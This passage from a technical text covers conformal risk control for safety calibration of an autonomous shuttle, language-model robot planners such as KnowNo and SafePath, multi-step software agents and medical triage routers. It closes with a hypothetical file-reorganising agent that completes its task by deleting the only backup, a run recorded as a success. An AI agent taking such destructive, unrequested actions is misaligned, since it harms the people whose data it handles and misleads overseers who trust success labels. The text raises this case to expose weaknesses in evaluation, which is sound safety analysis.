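This approach needs a loss to measure and a setting to adjust. Let λ be the safety margin, in metres, that the planner keeps around every pedestrian, and let L_i(λ) be the loss in crossing i when the shuttle drives with that margin. The simplest loss is 1 if a hazard occurs and 0 otherwise. A graded loss could instead measure how far the shuttle intrudes on a required distance. For a chatbot, the loss could be 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

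### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to losses of this kind. From n recorded episodes, the method picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss in the recorded episodes and B is the largest loss possible. The expected loss in a new episode is then at most α. The theorem assumes that the episodes are exchangeable and that the loss in each episode never increases as λ grows. It also assumes that the largest setting keeps the loss at or below α in every episode. The proof has four steps:

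1. Imagine that the engineers already knew the losses in the new crossing. Let λ′ be the smallest margin at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α.
2. The order of the crossings does not affect λ′. By exchangeability, the new crossing's loss at λ′ is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 losses, so its expected value is at most α.
3. The engineers don't know the new loss, so the rule replaces it with B, the worst case. This makes the condition harder to meet, so the chosen margin is at least λ′.
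4. A larger margin never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen margin is also at most α.

α cannot be lower than B/(n+1), because that term remains even if no recorded crossing has any loss. For a yes-or-no loss, this means n ≥ 1/α − 1. The assumption about the largest setting is also hard to meet for such a loss, because it requires a setting at which no crossing ever ends in a hazard, which might be refusing to enter the crossing.

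The rule keeps the expected loss close to the permitted loss. If episodes are independent and the loss has no jumps at predictable settings, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1). In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of a gut polyp's pixels that an image model missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the model missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

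A graded loss lets minor and severe outcomes offset each other. If a collision counts as 1 and an intrusion on the required distance as 0.1, a 1% limit permits a collision in 1% of crossings or an intrusion in 10%. The engineers can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each outcome, calibrating a margin for each, and using the largest margin. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every limit then holds without dividing α among them, because a larger margin cannot increase the other losses.

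### An example with 999 crossings

Suppose the engineers have 999 crossings and want at most 1% of new ones to result in a hazard. With k failures, the left side of the rule is (k + 1)/1000, so conformal risk control accepts a margin with up to nine failures.

If a larger margin never causes a hazard, every crossing has a smallest safe margin, which serves as its nonconformity score. Conformal risk control then picks the 990th smallest of these values, as split conformal prediction would. The guarantee is therefore only marginal, averaged over possible calibration sets, while the safety case concerns the one shuttle that the engineers calibrated.

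*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for that one shuttle. The method computes an upper confidence limit on the risk at each margin and picks the smallest margin at which the limit is below α and stays below it for all larger margins. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the true risk at the chosen margin is at most α. The true risk can exceed α only if the confidence limit falls below the true risk at the margin where the true risk crosses α. This is a single event with probability at most δ, so the method needs no correction for the number of margins it compares.

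For yes-or-no losses, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial limit. At δ = 0.05, four failures in 999 crossings give an upper limit of 0.91% and five give 1.05%, so the method accepts at most four. The table assumes independent crossings and no tied margins:

| | Conformal risk control | Exact binomial limit, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures accepted in 999 crossings | 9 | 4 |
| Average hazard rate over many calibrations | 1.0% | 0.5% |
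| Chance that the calibrated shuttle exceeds 1% | 46% | 2.9% |
| Chance that it exceeds 1.5% | 7% | 0.1% |

A manufacturer that calibrates hundreds of different systems may care about the average. For a single shuttle design, a 46% chance of exceeding the limit is hard to defend, so the binomial limit is the better choice.

The drawback is that good systems often fail the test. If the engineers test one preset margin with a true hazard rate of 0.5%, half the limit, they see more than four failures 56% of the time.

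### When a larger margin causes a collision

Enlarging a prediction set cannot lower its coverage, because the larger set contains everything the smaller one does, but enlarging a safety margin can cause new hazards. The shuttle may swerve away from one pedestrian into the path of a cyclist, or stop in the middle of the road. A larger margin also changes when the shuttle arrives, so a crossing that was safe with a margin of 1.5 metres may end in a hazard at 2 metres and be safe again at 2.5.

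Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, observed such collisions when they simulated a robot among pedestrians from recorded video. The planner kept the robot out of adaptive prediction sets. When these sets grew so large that no path remained, the robot stood still and pedestrians sometimes ran into it. The simulation probably overstates this danger, because people in a recording cannot step around a robot. A shuttle that stops suddenly in front of a lorry faces a similar danger.

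The two methods depend on monotonicity to different degrees. Conformal risk control requires that a larger margin never increase the loss in any individual crossing. The method of Bates and colleagues requires only that a larger margin not increase the overall hazard rate, so some crossings can get worse. Freezing can violate both conditions.

Without monotonicity, conformal risk control can exceed its target by any amount that the loss allows. In a counterexample from *Conformal Risk Control*, m settings each fail with probability p, independently of one another, and one final setting is perfectly safe. The rule takes the first setting that looks good. If q is the probability that an unsafe setting passes by luck, the expected loss is

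p · (1 − (1 − q)^m).

For 999 crossings, a 1% target and p = 2%, the chance q of seeing nine or fewer failures is 0.47%. With 100 unsafe settings, the expected hazard rate is 0.76%, still below the target. With 1,000, it is 1.98%, because at least one unsafe setting nearly always passes. Real margins that differ by a centimetre give similar outcomes, so they have far fewer independent chances to pass by luck than the settings in this example.

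One remedy is to replace each loss with the worst loss at that margin or any larger one. The new loss is monotone, so the theorem applies again. But suppose three crossings end in a hazard at 2 metres, and 12 others end in one only at 4 metres, where the shuttle freezes. Under the modified loss, 2 metres has 15 failures instead of three, and the calibration rejects it. The engineers can reduce this effect by excluding very large margins before they look at the data.

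Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, keep the original loss and lower the target instead. They prove that, with m settings and independent episodes, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n·ln(2m))),

provided that the expected loss at the last setting is at most α. Calibrating at α − D then restores the original target, if the last setting also meets this lower level. For 100 settings and 1,000 episodes, D is 5.6 percentage points. The lowered target is positive for α = 1% only with about 32,000 episodes.

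They tested this on an object detector with a loss that rose with missed objects and also with an excessive number of boxes. The target was 33%, with 2,500 images for calibration and 800 for testing, over 3,000 random splits:

| Method | Splits with a test loss above 33% | Average number of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal risk control | 48% | 5.1 |
| Worst loss at this or any larger setting | 2% | 12.6 |
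| Lowered target | 1% | 8.7 |

The standard method did better than the table suggests. Its average loss was close to 33%, and exceeding the target in about half of the splits is normal for a guarantee that holds on average. The good result for the lowered target is empirical and not guaranteed by the theorem, which requires the last setting to have an expected loss of at most about 29%, because the measured loss at that setting was 32%.

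*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, a limit on how much the loss changes when one episode leaves the calibration data. Suppose a rule keeps the risk at α − β on the full data. If removing an episode raises the expected loss by at most β compared with that rule, the expected loss in a new episode is at most α. For monotone losses, β is zero. For smooth losses, β shrinks like 1/n if the average loss crosses α steeply and stays well above it at all smaller settings. A yes-or-no hazard loss is not smooth, so this result doesn't cover it.

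Another result covers systems that decline difficult cases, such as a shuttle that hands some crossings to a remote operator. The share of failures among the crossings it keeps can rise or fall as it becomes more selective. Here β is 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n+1), where K is the largest number of ranks by which the confidence threshold moves when one case is removed. With 999 crossings, α = 1% and an average K of five, β is 0.99 percentage points, almost as large as the 1% target. The engineers would have to estimate E[K] by resampling their data, which adds error.

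### Learn then test

For rare failures and a moderate number of settings, a statistical test of each setting is usually the best remedy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proceed in three steps:

1. List the settings in advance. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds α.
2. Compute a p-value for each setting, here the probability of seeing so few failures if the true hazard rate were exactly α.
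3. Accept settings by a rule that limits the chance of even one false acceptance to δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting has a true risk of at most α. The engineers can then choose any of them, such as the one with the shortest travel time, even if they compare travel times on the same data. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

The simplest rule for step 3 is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of N settings at level δ/N. With 999 crossings, α = 1% and δ = 0.05, a single preset margin passes with up to four failures. If ten margins are tested, each passes with up to two failures, and if 100 are tested, each passes with at most one. The lowered target requires far more episodes, 32,000, because the bound D allows for the full range of the loss, whereas the binomial test uses the low variance of rare failures.

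Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The engineers fix an order, test each margin at the full level δ, and stop at the first margin that fails its test. Each margin can then pass with up to four failures. The order must not depend on the calibration data, and a poor order can end the test early. If the shuttle tends to freeze at 3 metres, a sequence that starts there may stop immediately and never reach a good margin of 2 metres. The engineers can also start at several points if they divide δ among them.

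For graded losses, *Learn then Test* uses a p-value that combines the general inequalities of Hoeffding and Bentkus. This p-value is slightly too strict for yes-or-no losses and would allow only three failures in 999 crossings, so the exact binomial test is better here.

### Conformal decision theory

Calibration before deployment assumes that new crossings resemble the recorded ones. Lekeufack and colleagues drop this assumption by adjusting the decision rule while the system runs. If λ is a margin, so that larger values mean more caution, their update is

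λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − ε),

where ℓ_t is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1, ε is the target and η the step size. The update has the same form as adaptive conformal inference, but it acts on the planner's behaviour instead of the coverage level. An error in predicting a pedestrian far from the route therefore causes no extra caution if it leads to no loss.

The guarantee requires the system to be "eventually safe". There must be a margin λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if the margin stays at or above λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the pedestrians do. The margin then never exceeds λ_safe + Kη. Adding up the updates gives, for every t from K onwards,

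average loss over t steps ≤ ε + [(λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K] / t,

as long as the starting margin λ₁ is at most λ_safe + η. If the shuttle starts at λ_safe and needs ten steps to become safe, the extra term is 17 percentage points over a 60-step crossing. It falls to 0.1 points only after 10,000 steps.

An output set can always be made safe by including every possible answer, but a vehicle has no equivalent option when somebody steps out directly in front of it. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that establishing whether a safe decision exists requires knowledge of the particular system.

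In the pedestrian simulation, the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres to the nearest person. The robot had the same start and goal every time, in one crowded scene:

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Adaptive prediction sets, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | In all three runs |
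| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m | In none of three runs |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

The controller with larger steps avoided collisions and was faster than the planner with prediction sets, which supports calibrating decisions directly. But every run in the table met the target, even the one in which the robot ignored pedestrians. An average distance is almost useless for judging whether collisions occur, so the theorem does not guarantee the controller's good results, which only show how it behaved in one scene.

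The guarantee fits another of their simulations better. A robot picks items from a conveyor belt, and the controller adjusts the belt's speed so that at most 5% of grasps fail. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the average failure rate stayed within the limit, although the controller did not know how speed affected failures. A long-run average is the right measure here because a dropped item does about the same harm whenever it happens. It suits the shuttle less well because later safe crossings do not make up for a hazard.

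Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates λ before deployment by applying conformal risk control to decisions. It again assumes monotone losses. They note that this version is difficult to use in practice because engineers must work out what the loss in every recorded episode would have been under decisions the system did not take.

### Calibration in simulation

Nobody can repeat a real crossing with the same pedestrians and a different margin. Replaying a recording does not help if the pedestrians would have reacted to the new margin. Conformal risk control on whole crossings therefore nearly always relies on a simulator. In a simulator, the shuttle can also fail without hurting anyone, and engineers can make dangerous situations as common as they like.

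If they do, they have to correct for the difference in frequency. *Conformal Risk Control* gives each episode a weight w, its probability in service divided by its probability in the simulation. For a new crossing with conditions x, the margin must satisfy

[Σ w_i L_i(λ) + w(x)B] / [Σ w_i + w(x)] ≤ α.

Suppose 2% of real crossings take place in fog, but the engineers simulate 500 in fog and 499 in clear weather. A foggy crossing then has a weight of about 0.04 and a clear one about 1.96. If 40 foggy and two clear crossings end in a hazard, the weighted failures total 5.52. For a new crossing in clear weather, the left side is (5.52 + 1.96)/1000, or 0.75%, which meets a 1% target despite the 42 failures. The guarantee is for the average over all weather, so it can hold even though the shuttle failed in 8% of the simulated crossings in fog.

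Underrepresented conditions have the opposite effect. If only 2% of the simulated crossings were foggy but 10% of the real ones are, each foggy crossing has a weight of 5. The smallest target that 999 crossings can support in fog is then about 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Aldirawi and colleagues extend their bound to weighted losses, and the excess term in the extended bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

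Weights for weather correct only for how often each condition occurs. Engineers who use them must still assume that a foggy crossing in the simulator is as dangerous as a real one, which is the most doubtful assumption about simulators. Rendered fog may be easier for the detector than real fog, and simulated pedestrians may be more predictable than real ones. Weights could in principle account for these differences too, but the engineers would need to know the probability of every complete crossing, both in the simulator and in reality.

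Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound for unknown differences, based on the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Their general bound adds B times this distance for every calibration case, so it is far too loose with 999 cases. For independent episodes, a simpler argument adds B times the distance only once. The chosen margin does not depend on the new crossing, so moving that crossing from the simulator to the street changes its expected loss by at most this amount.

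Even this version is useless for raw camera data. If a careful observer can always tell rendered images from real ones, the event "this image is rendered" has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 on the street. The distance is then 1, and the bound rules nothing out. The engineers could instead compare only the outcomes in the two worlds, but they would need to know how often the shuttle fails on real streets.

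Learn then test offers a better approach, in which the engineers use the simulator to find and rank promising margins, then test them in that order on real crossings. If the simulator is wrong, they may test a poor margin first and obtain no result, but the error guarantee still holds because it depends only on the real crossings. The engineers can also test different margins on different crossings, so they don't have to repeat any crossing. A safety driver will have to intervene in some of these tests, and the engineers should count every intervention as a failure unless they can show that the shuttle would have stopped in time.

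### Direct and composed bounds

Direct calibration has an advantage over a joint score for all modules because it doesn't count harmless misses as failures. The joint score counts every crossing with a miss as a failure, so it requires larger regions than the planner needs. Both methods need at least 99 crossings for a 1% limit.

| | Composed from module coverage | Calibrated on hazards |
|---|---|---|
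| What counts as a failure | Any miss, or a step with no safe action | A hazard |
| Late braking or a planner fault | Needs a separate argument | Included if it occurs in the episodes |
| Dependence between errors | Needs a union bound or joint data | Included |
| Data | Labelled recordings, some from suppliers | Complete runs of the final system |
| After a new planner | Module bounds may remain usable | All runs must be repeated |

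Whole-system losses can also cover failures unrelated to accuracy. *Black-Box Edge AI Model Selection with Conformal Latency and Accuracy Guarantees* (Kalør and Ohtsuki, 2025) considers a device that sends images to a server over a wireless link and needs the answer by a deadline. The method limits the expected loss among on-time answers to α and the probability of a late answer to β. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, the probability that an answer is wrong or late is at most α + β. A detector's coverage, measured offline, would not include the late answers. The images in the paper are independent of one another and of the system's earlier answers, unlike the shuttle's, so the shuttle would still need whole crossings as its episodes.

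Direct calibration is the stronger argument when the limit is around 1% per crossing and the engineers can test the finished shuttle. However, the result applies only to one version of the system in one population of crossings, which is why Tabbara and colleagues use new runs of the final switching policy for their trajectory check. A composed argument can reuse more of its evidence, but a new planner may expose the detector to views that its calibration did not include.

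Direct calibration takes a lot of testing when engineers update the system often. After a failed test, they will want to correct the planner and run the same 999 crossings again, but the second test would be invalid because they designed the correction around those crossings. They need 999 new ones from the same population. Repeated testing also increases the chance of a false pass. If they test ten releases at δ = 0.05 and all ten exceed the hazard limit, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. Reducing δ to 0.005 for each release limits this chance to 5%, but to pass, a release can then have at most two failures in 999 crossings instead of four.

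## Language-model planners and multi-step agents

Testing whole crossings suits a shuttle because every crossing is the same kind of task. A household robot that follows spoken instructions, or a software agent that searches the web and runs programs, gets a different task each time. The language model that chooses its actions can be confidently wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that applies conformal prediction to such planners. Its prediction sets contain possible next actions.

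### KnowNo

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo proceeds in four steps:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four different candidate actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option. The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor substitute, because it depends on the sentence's length.
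3. The prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂. The nonconformity score behind q̂ is one minus the model's confidence in the right option.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a human, who picks the right option from the set or stops the robot if the right option isn't there. If E is right, the human names the action.

A set of actions needs different downstream logic from a set of positions. The shuttle's planner looks for one action that is safe for every position in the disc. A set of actions may contain only one right action, and coverage doesn't show which one it is. Coverage leads to the right action only if the set has a single member or if someone who knows the answer chooses from it.

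Ren and colleagues calibrate on 400 labelled examples. They use a stricter level than the limit on misses, so that the limit holds with 99% confidence despite the risk of unlucky calibration data. For a 15% limit, this means calibrating at about 11%.

In a task with several steps, each action changes the model's next input, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole plan as one calibration case. The plan's joint score is one minus the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step, which is the largest nonconformity score in the plan. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.35 and 0.8, the score is 0.65.

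If the calibration quantile of these scores is 0.7, then at each step the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. It can build these sets one at a time, without knowing the later steps, because the lowest confidence in a plan is at least 0.3 exactly when the confidence at every step is at least 0.3. The step-by-step sets therefore contain the same plans as a set computed over whole plans.

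The calibration plans show what the model sees after a series of correct actions. In service, the robot's own actions determine what it sees, which can invalidate a calibration, as it did for the robot among chairs. KnowNo avoids this problem because, until the first miss, either the robot or the human has chosen the correct action at every step, so the situations match those in the calibration data. After the first miss they may differ, but the task already counts as failed.

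The argument needs more care when several actions are acceptable, as when a guest wants a soda and both Coke and Sprite are on the table. Calibration then uses the acceptable action the model is most confident in, and the human must choose by the same rule, even if they would prefer the other drink. The robot will also ask for help when every option in the set is acceptable, although the answer can't prevent an error.

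### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a chosen level. They tuned this level so both methods produced the right plan equally often. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three items of toy food over several steps. In the other, a mobile robot carried out single-step tasks in an office kitchen.

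| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | none | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | none | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Overall, Ren and colleagues report 10–24% less human help than with the baselines. The table shows a reduction of 14 percentage points in both experiments, and the 24% comes from simulated tasks with very ambiguous instructions. The reduction in the sorting experiment was smaller when counted by whole task, because the robot asked at least one question in 92% of tasks with KnowNo and in all of them with the simpler rule. The sorting experiment had only 50 trials, so a completion rate of 74% is compatible with a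 true rate from 60% to 85%.

The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the planner asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of content, the kitchen planner still found the right plan in 87% of tests, but it asked for help in 86% of tests.

### Premises between the right option and a finished task

In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, which is below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of action, and a finished task requires five further premises:

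1. The right action is among the candidates, or the human can supply it.
2. The text describes the scene correctly. If the object detector reports the metal bowl as plastic, the model may choose the wrong bowl with full confidence.
3. The robot's skills work, so that "pick up the bowl" ends with the bowl in the gripper.
4. The human answers correctly.
5. New tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and the language model is the one that the engineers calibrated.

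Ren and colleagues list the scene description, the skills and the human's answers as limitations. An engineer who can estimate how often each of these fails can use the union bound to add their failure rates to the prediction sets' miss rate. If the sets miss in 5% of tasks, the description is wrong in 3%, a skill fails in 4% and the human gives a wrong answer in 2%, up to 14% of tasks can fail. The assumption about the distribution can't be added as another term, because the 5% depends on it.

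Later work has mostly addressed the candidate options. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) replaces the generated options with a fixed list of all 28 combinations of a skill and an object. Its robots do household tasks in a simulator. They choose in turn, each using its own language model, which is given the earlier choices. The joint score is again based on the lowest confidence, now over all robots and steps.

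A planner's generated options may not include a valid one. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for four joint actions for a whole team of robots, at least one was valid in 95% of steps with one robot, 85% with two, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Asking for six, eight or ten options hardly helped with three robots. Option E preserves the guarantee when no generated option is valid, but if this happens often, the human writes much of the plan.

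With the fixed menu, the planner found a correct plan in 94.6% of missions at a target of 90%, and in 96.6% at a target of 95%, averaged over 50 repetitions with 110 missions. It asked for help with 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. The menu works only if someone can list every action in advance. Wang and colleagues also assume perfect skills, a known environment and a human who answers faithfully.

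They also let robots avoid asking a question by choosing again in a different order. This reduced the prediction sets to one option in two of five test scenarios. They argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration missions also use varying orders. But a robot that repeats the choice until a single option remains is selecting for confidence, which is sometimes misplaced. In a one-step task, one extra attempt could double the permitted miss rate, since the miss may occur in either order. The main experiments did not use this feature, so their success rates are not evidence that it is safe.

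Human error limits how much a stricter target can achieve. Suppose a mission has 20 decisions, the robots ask as often as in these experiments, and the human gets 10% of the answers wrong. At α = 10%, the robots ask 0.89 questions per mission, and the bound on failure is 18.9% (10% + 8.9%). At α = 5%, they ask 1.62 questions, and the bound rises to 21.2% (5% + 16.2%).

Some newer planners keep the same construction. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for conformal planning and still uses the worst error over all steps of a mission as its score. *CommCP* (2026) calibrates the messages that robots send each other while they explore a building together.

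### SafePath

*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) tries to rely less on a human. One language model proposes four three-second paths for a car, and a second selects among them by letter, which gives a conformal set as in KnowNo. If the set has one path, the car takes it. If it has several similar paths, the car takes the one with the fewest predicted collisions. A human takes over only if the paths differ widely or the set is empty.

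The first theorem states that the set contains a safe path with probability at least 1 − α, assuming that every path in the driving data is safe. The second states that the path the car takes is also safe with this probability, but this doesn't follow. The set may also contain a similar path that hits a cyclist whom the safe path misses by half a metre. Doula and colleagues measure similarity with a language model that compares the meaning of texts, and the proof doesn't connect this similarity to the distance from a cyclist.

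The experiments depend almost entirely on this step. At the default similarity threshold, the human never took over. The reported 77% reduction in uncertainty compares the one path the car takes with about 4.4 paths in a comparable conformal set, so any rule that picks a single path would achieve it. For the coverage test, Doula and colleagues added the recorded driver's path to the candidates, so the test doesn't show how often the first model proposes a safe path. Even with that path added, coverage was three percentage points below a 90% target and 13 points below a 50% target.

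The planned paths collided in 0.13% of cases on the nuScenes data, compared with 0.44% for GPT-Driver, an earlier language-model planner. In ten simulated drives with reacting traffic, the success rate was 98%, compared with 73%. These improvements are useful, but the guarantee doesn't explain them. The paper reports the 0.13% result at α = 0.3 in one place and at α = 0.5 in another. At those levels, up to 30% or 50% of the sets may contain no safe path. Selecting the path with the fewest predicted collisions probably accounts for most of the gain.

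### Fifty steps at 99%

A software agent may take dozens of steps without human help. Suppose it takes 50, and the prediction set at each step contains the right action with probability 99%. By the union bound, up to half of all tasks (50 × 1%) could then contain a miss. Even if the misses were independent, 39.5% of tasks would contain at least one. A joint score for the whole run avoids adding up the miss probabilities of the steps, as it does for the shuttle's 60 time steps.

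*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that calibrated confidence at each step doesn't imply calibrated confidence in the whole run. As with the shuttle's modules, multiplying the separate probabilities assumes that the errors are independent. In tests with four models and up to 50 steps, errors within a run were coupled. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

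Runs also vary in length. A joint score can handle this because it takes the worst step in each run, but long runs have more steps where a miss can occur. The failures may therefore be concentrated in long tasks, just as a detector's misses may be concentrated in dangerous scenes. Lin and colleagues observed a related effect in the agents' confidence, where averaging over all stages of the runs hid overconfidence that appeared only late.

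According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools that gather evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. This doesn't invalidate a conformal threshold if the calibration runs contain the same overconfidence. But if engineers calibrate an agent without web search and add it later, the old threshold will probably accept too much.

### Calibrating complete agent runs

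Open-ended tasks rarely have a short list of possible answers, so a prediction set is often impractical. The engineers can instead calibrate the decision whether to accept the agent's result. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, do this for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step gets a risk score S_j between 0 and 1, for example from a tool's error flag or a check that the retrieved text supports the answer. The score for a run is

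S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T).

The system accepts the run if S is at most λ, and otherwise abstains, searches again or passes the case to a human. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which any step failed. Conformal risk control picks the largest λ that keeps the expected loss below α. As with the shuttle's crossings, complete runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within them need not be.

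Opoku and Banahene prove that checking only the final answer can miss part of this risk. Suppose the system accepts 900 of 1,000 runs. In 20 of them the answer is visibly wrong, and in another 50 it looks fine but rests on a faulty tool output. Calibrating on final answers controls the visible errors, which are 2% of all runs, but ignores the 5% with faulty tool outputs. In their experiments, which included a live agent, calibrating on final answers missed such failures, while calibrating on whole runs kept the accepted risk below its target.

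The formula for S tends to give longer runs higher scores. If every step scores 0.02, a run of five steps scores 0.10 and a run of 50 steps scores 0.64. A single threshold may therefore send nearly all long tasks to a human. This doesn't affect the guarantee, but it can remove the reason for using an agent.

The loss is also zero whenever the system intervenes, even if a second search leads to another wrong answer or the human makes a mistake. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run before the final answer. This matters for agents that send messages or change files, because rejecting the result at the end doesn't undo those actions.

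Someone must also decide which calibration runs failed. Opoku and Banahene allow human audits, known answers, programmed checks or a fixed "verifier", which may be another model. If the verifier detects only 70% of failures, a measured risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 7.1%. Accepted failures are likely to be harder to detect than average, because they have passed the agent's own checks and models tend to make the same mistakes. If the verifier detects only 40% of them, the same measured risk corresponds to a true risk of 12.5%. The engineers can estimate this detection rate by having people check a random sample of accepted runs.

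To handle changing conditions, Opoku and Banahene weight the calibration runs by their similarity to the current one and report the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 1,000 recorded runs have an effective sample size of 50, the threshold is based on roughly 50 runs' worth of evidence.

Some tasks have no clear line between success and failure. *SeekerGym* (2026) tests agents that gather information. It uses conformal prediction to put an interval around the share of relevant information an agent has found. A user could then require a minimum share before relying on the result.

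### Risk-constrained routing in medicine

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates accept-or-escalate decisions for chest X-rays. For each of 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart, the system either accepts the automatic result or sends the case for review. The target is that at most 5% of all cases are both accepted and wrong.

The design has three stages. Five neural networks estimate the probability of each finding. A small network then estimates how likely the result is to be wrong, using the average probability, the networks' disagreement, two measures of uncertainty in their outputs, and how unusual the image is. Finally, conformal risk control uses images that the earlier stages did not use to set a separate threshold for each finding.

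Li and colleagues tested the router both alone and attached to MedRAX, an agent in which a language model calls X-ray analysis tools and decides when to escalate. With MedRAX, the router used the agent's network and slightly altered copies of each image instead of the five networks.

| | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Findings within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH images, five networks, accept everything | 100% | 9.2% | 4 of 14 |
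| NIH images, five networks with router | 91.3% | 3.9% | 13 of 14 |
| NIH images, MedRAX alone | 62.9% | 5.7% | 7 of 14 |
| NIH images, MedRAX with router | 81.5% | 4.8% | 7 of 14 |
| CheXpert images, MedRAX alone | 65.6% | 20.9% | 4 of 12 |
| CheXpert images, MedRAX with router | 68.4% | 4.6% | 9 of 12 |

The router was clearly better than the language model at choosing which cases to escalate. On the NIH images, MedRAX accepted more cases with the router and still made fewer accepted errors on average. But accepted errors rose for some findings, including from 2.0% to 7.0% for lung nodules and from 1.6% to 5.6% for masses. Half of the findings exceeded the per-finding limit that the calibration was supposed to enforce. The MedRAX tests used samples of a few thousand images at most, so chance may explain the smaller excesses, but probably not an excess of two percentage points.

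The percentages are shares of all cases, so among the cases MedRAX accepted with the router on the NIH images, about 5.9% were wrong (4.8/81.5). As with the model cascades, a system can meet any limit of this kind by escalating nearly everything, so a report of the risk has to include the share of cases accepted. The method also treats each finding as a single decision and doesn't calibrate the sequence of tool calls that led to it.

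### Task failure and harm

The 5% limit counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally. If a disease is present in 1% of images, a system that always reports it as absent is wrong in only 1% of cases, so it meets the limit despite missing every case of the disease. A safety case would need a separate limit on the share of sick patients whose disease the system misses.

Robot planners have the same problem. In KnowNo, putting the metal bowl in the microwave and putting a block on the wrong side of a dish each count as one failure. A miss, where the prediction set leaves out the correct option, also doesn't always lead to a wrong action. If the set contains several wrong options, the human stops the robot and the task fails harmlessly. If it contains a single wrong option, the robot carries it out. Calibration limits how often misses happen but doesn't determine how many of them lead to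 a wrong action.

If every damaging action counts as a failure, a limit on failures is also a limit on damage, though 15% or 25% is far too high for a kitchen fire. For many software agents, even this limit is missing, because the labels only record whether the agent completed the task. Suppose a company calibrates an agent that reorganises files, with these results in 1,000 runs:

| | No damage | Damage |
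|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 930 | 10 |
| Task failed | 55 | 5 |

The failure rate is 6%. Damage occurred in 15 runs, but ten of those are labelled as successes because the agent completed the task, perhaps by deleting the only backup to make room. A set of correct next actions can also include harmful ones, because a label that marks an action as correct for the task doesn't record its side effects. The model's confidence in an answer is also a poor guide to safety. When Doula and colleagues had the car take the model's most confident path, 0.47% of paths collided at α = 0.3, compared with 0.37% when the path was chosen at random from the set.

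The engineers can calibrate on damage directly by running the agent with all its tools in an isolated copy of the company's systems and recording every harmful change. To show with 95% confidence that damage occurs in at most one run in 1,000, they need 2,995 independent runs with no damage. The result covers only the kinds of damage the reviewers look for. The company can also require human approval for irreversible actions, such as deletions and payments, regardless of the model's confidence. This rule doesn't depend on the labels, but it works only if people read what they approve.

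## Fault trees with uncertain component failure probabilities

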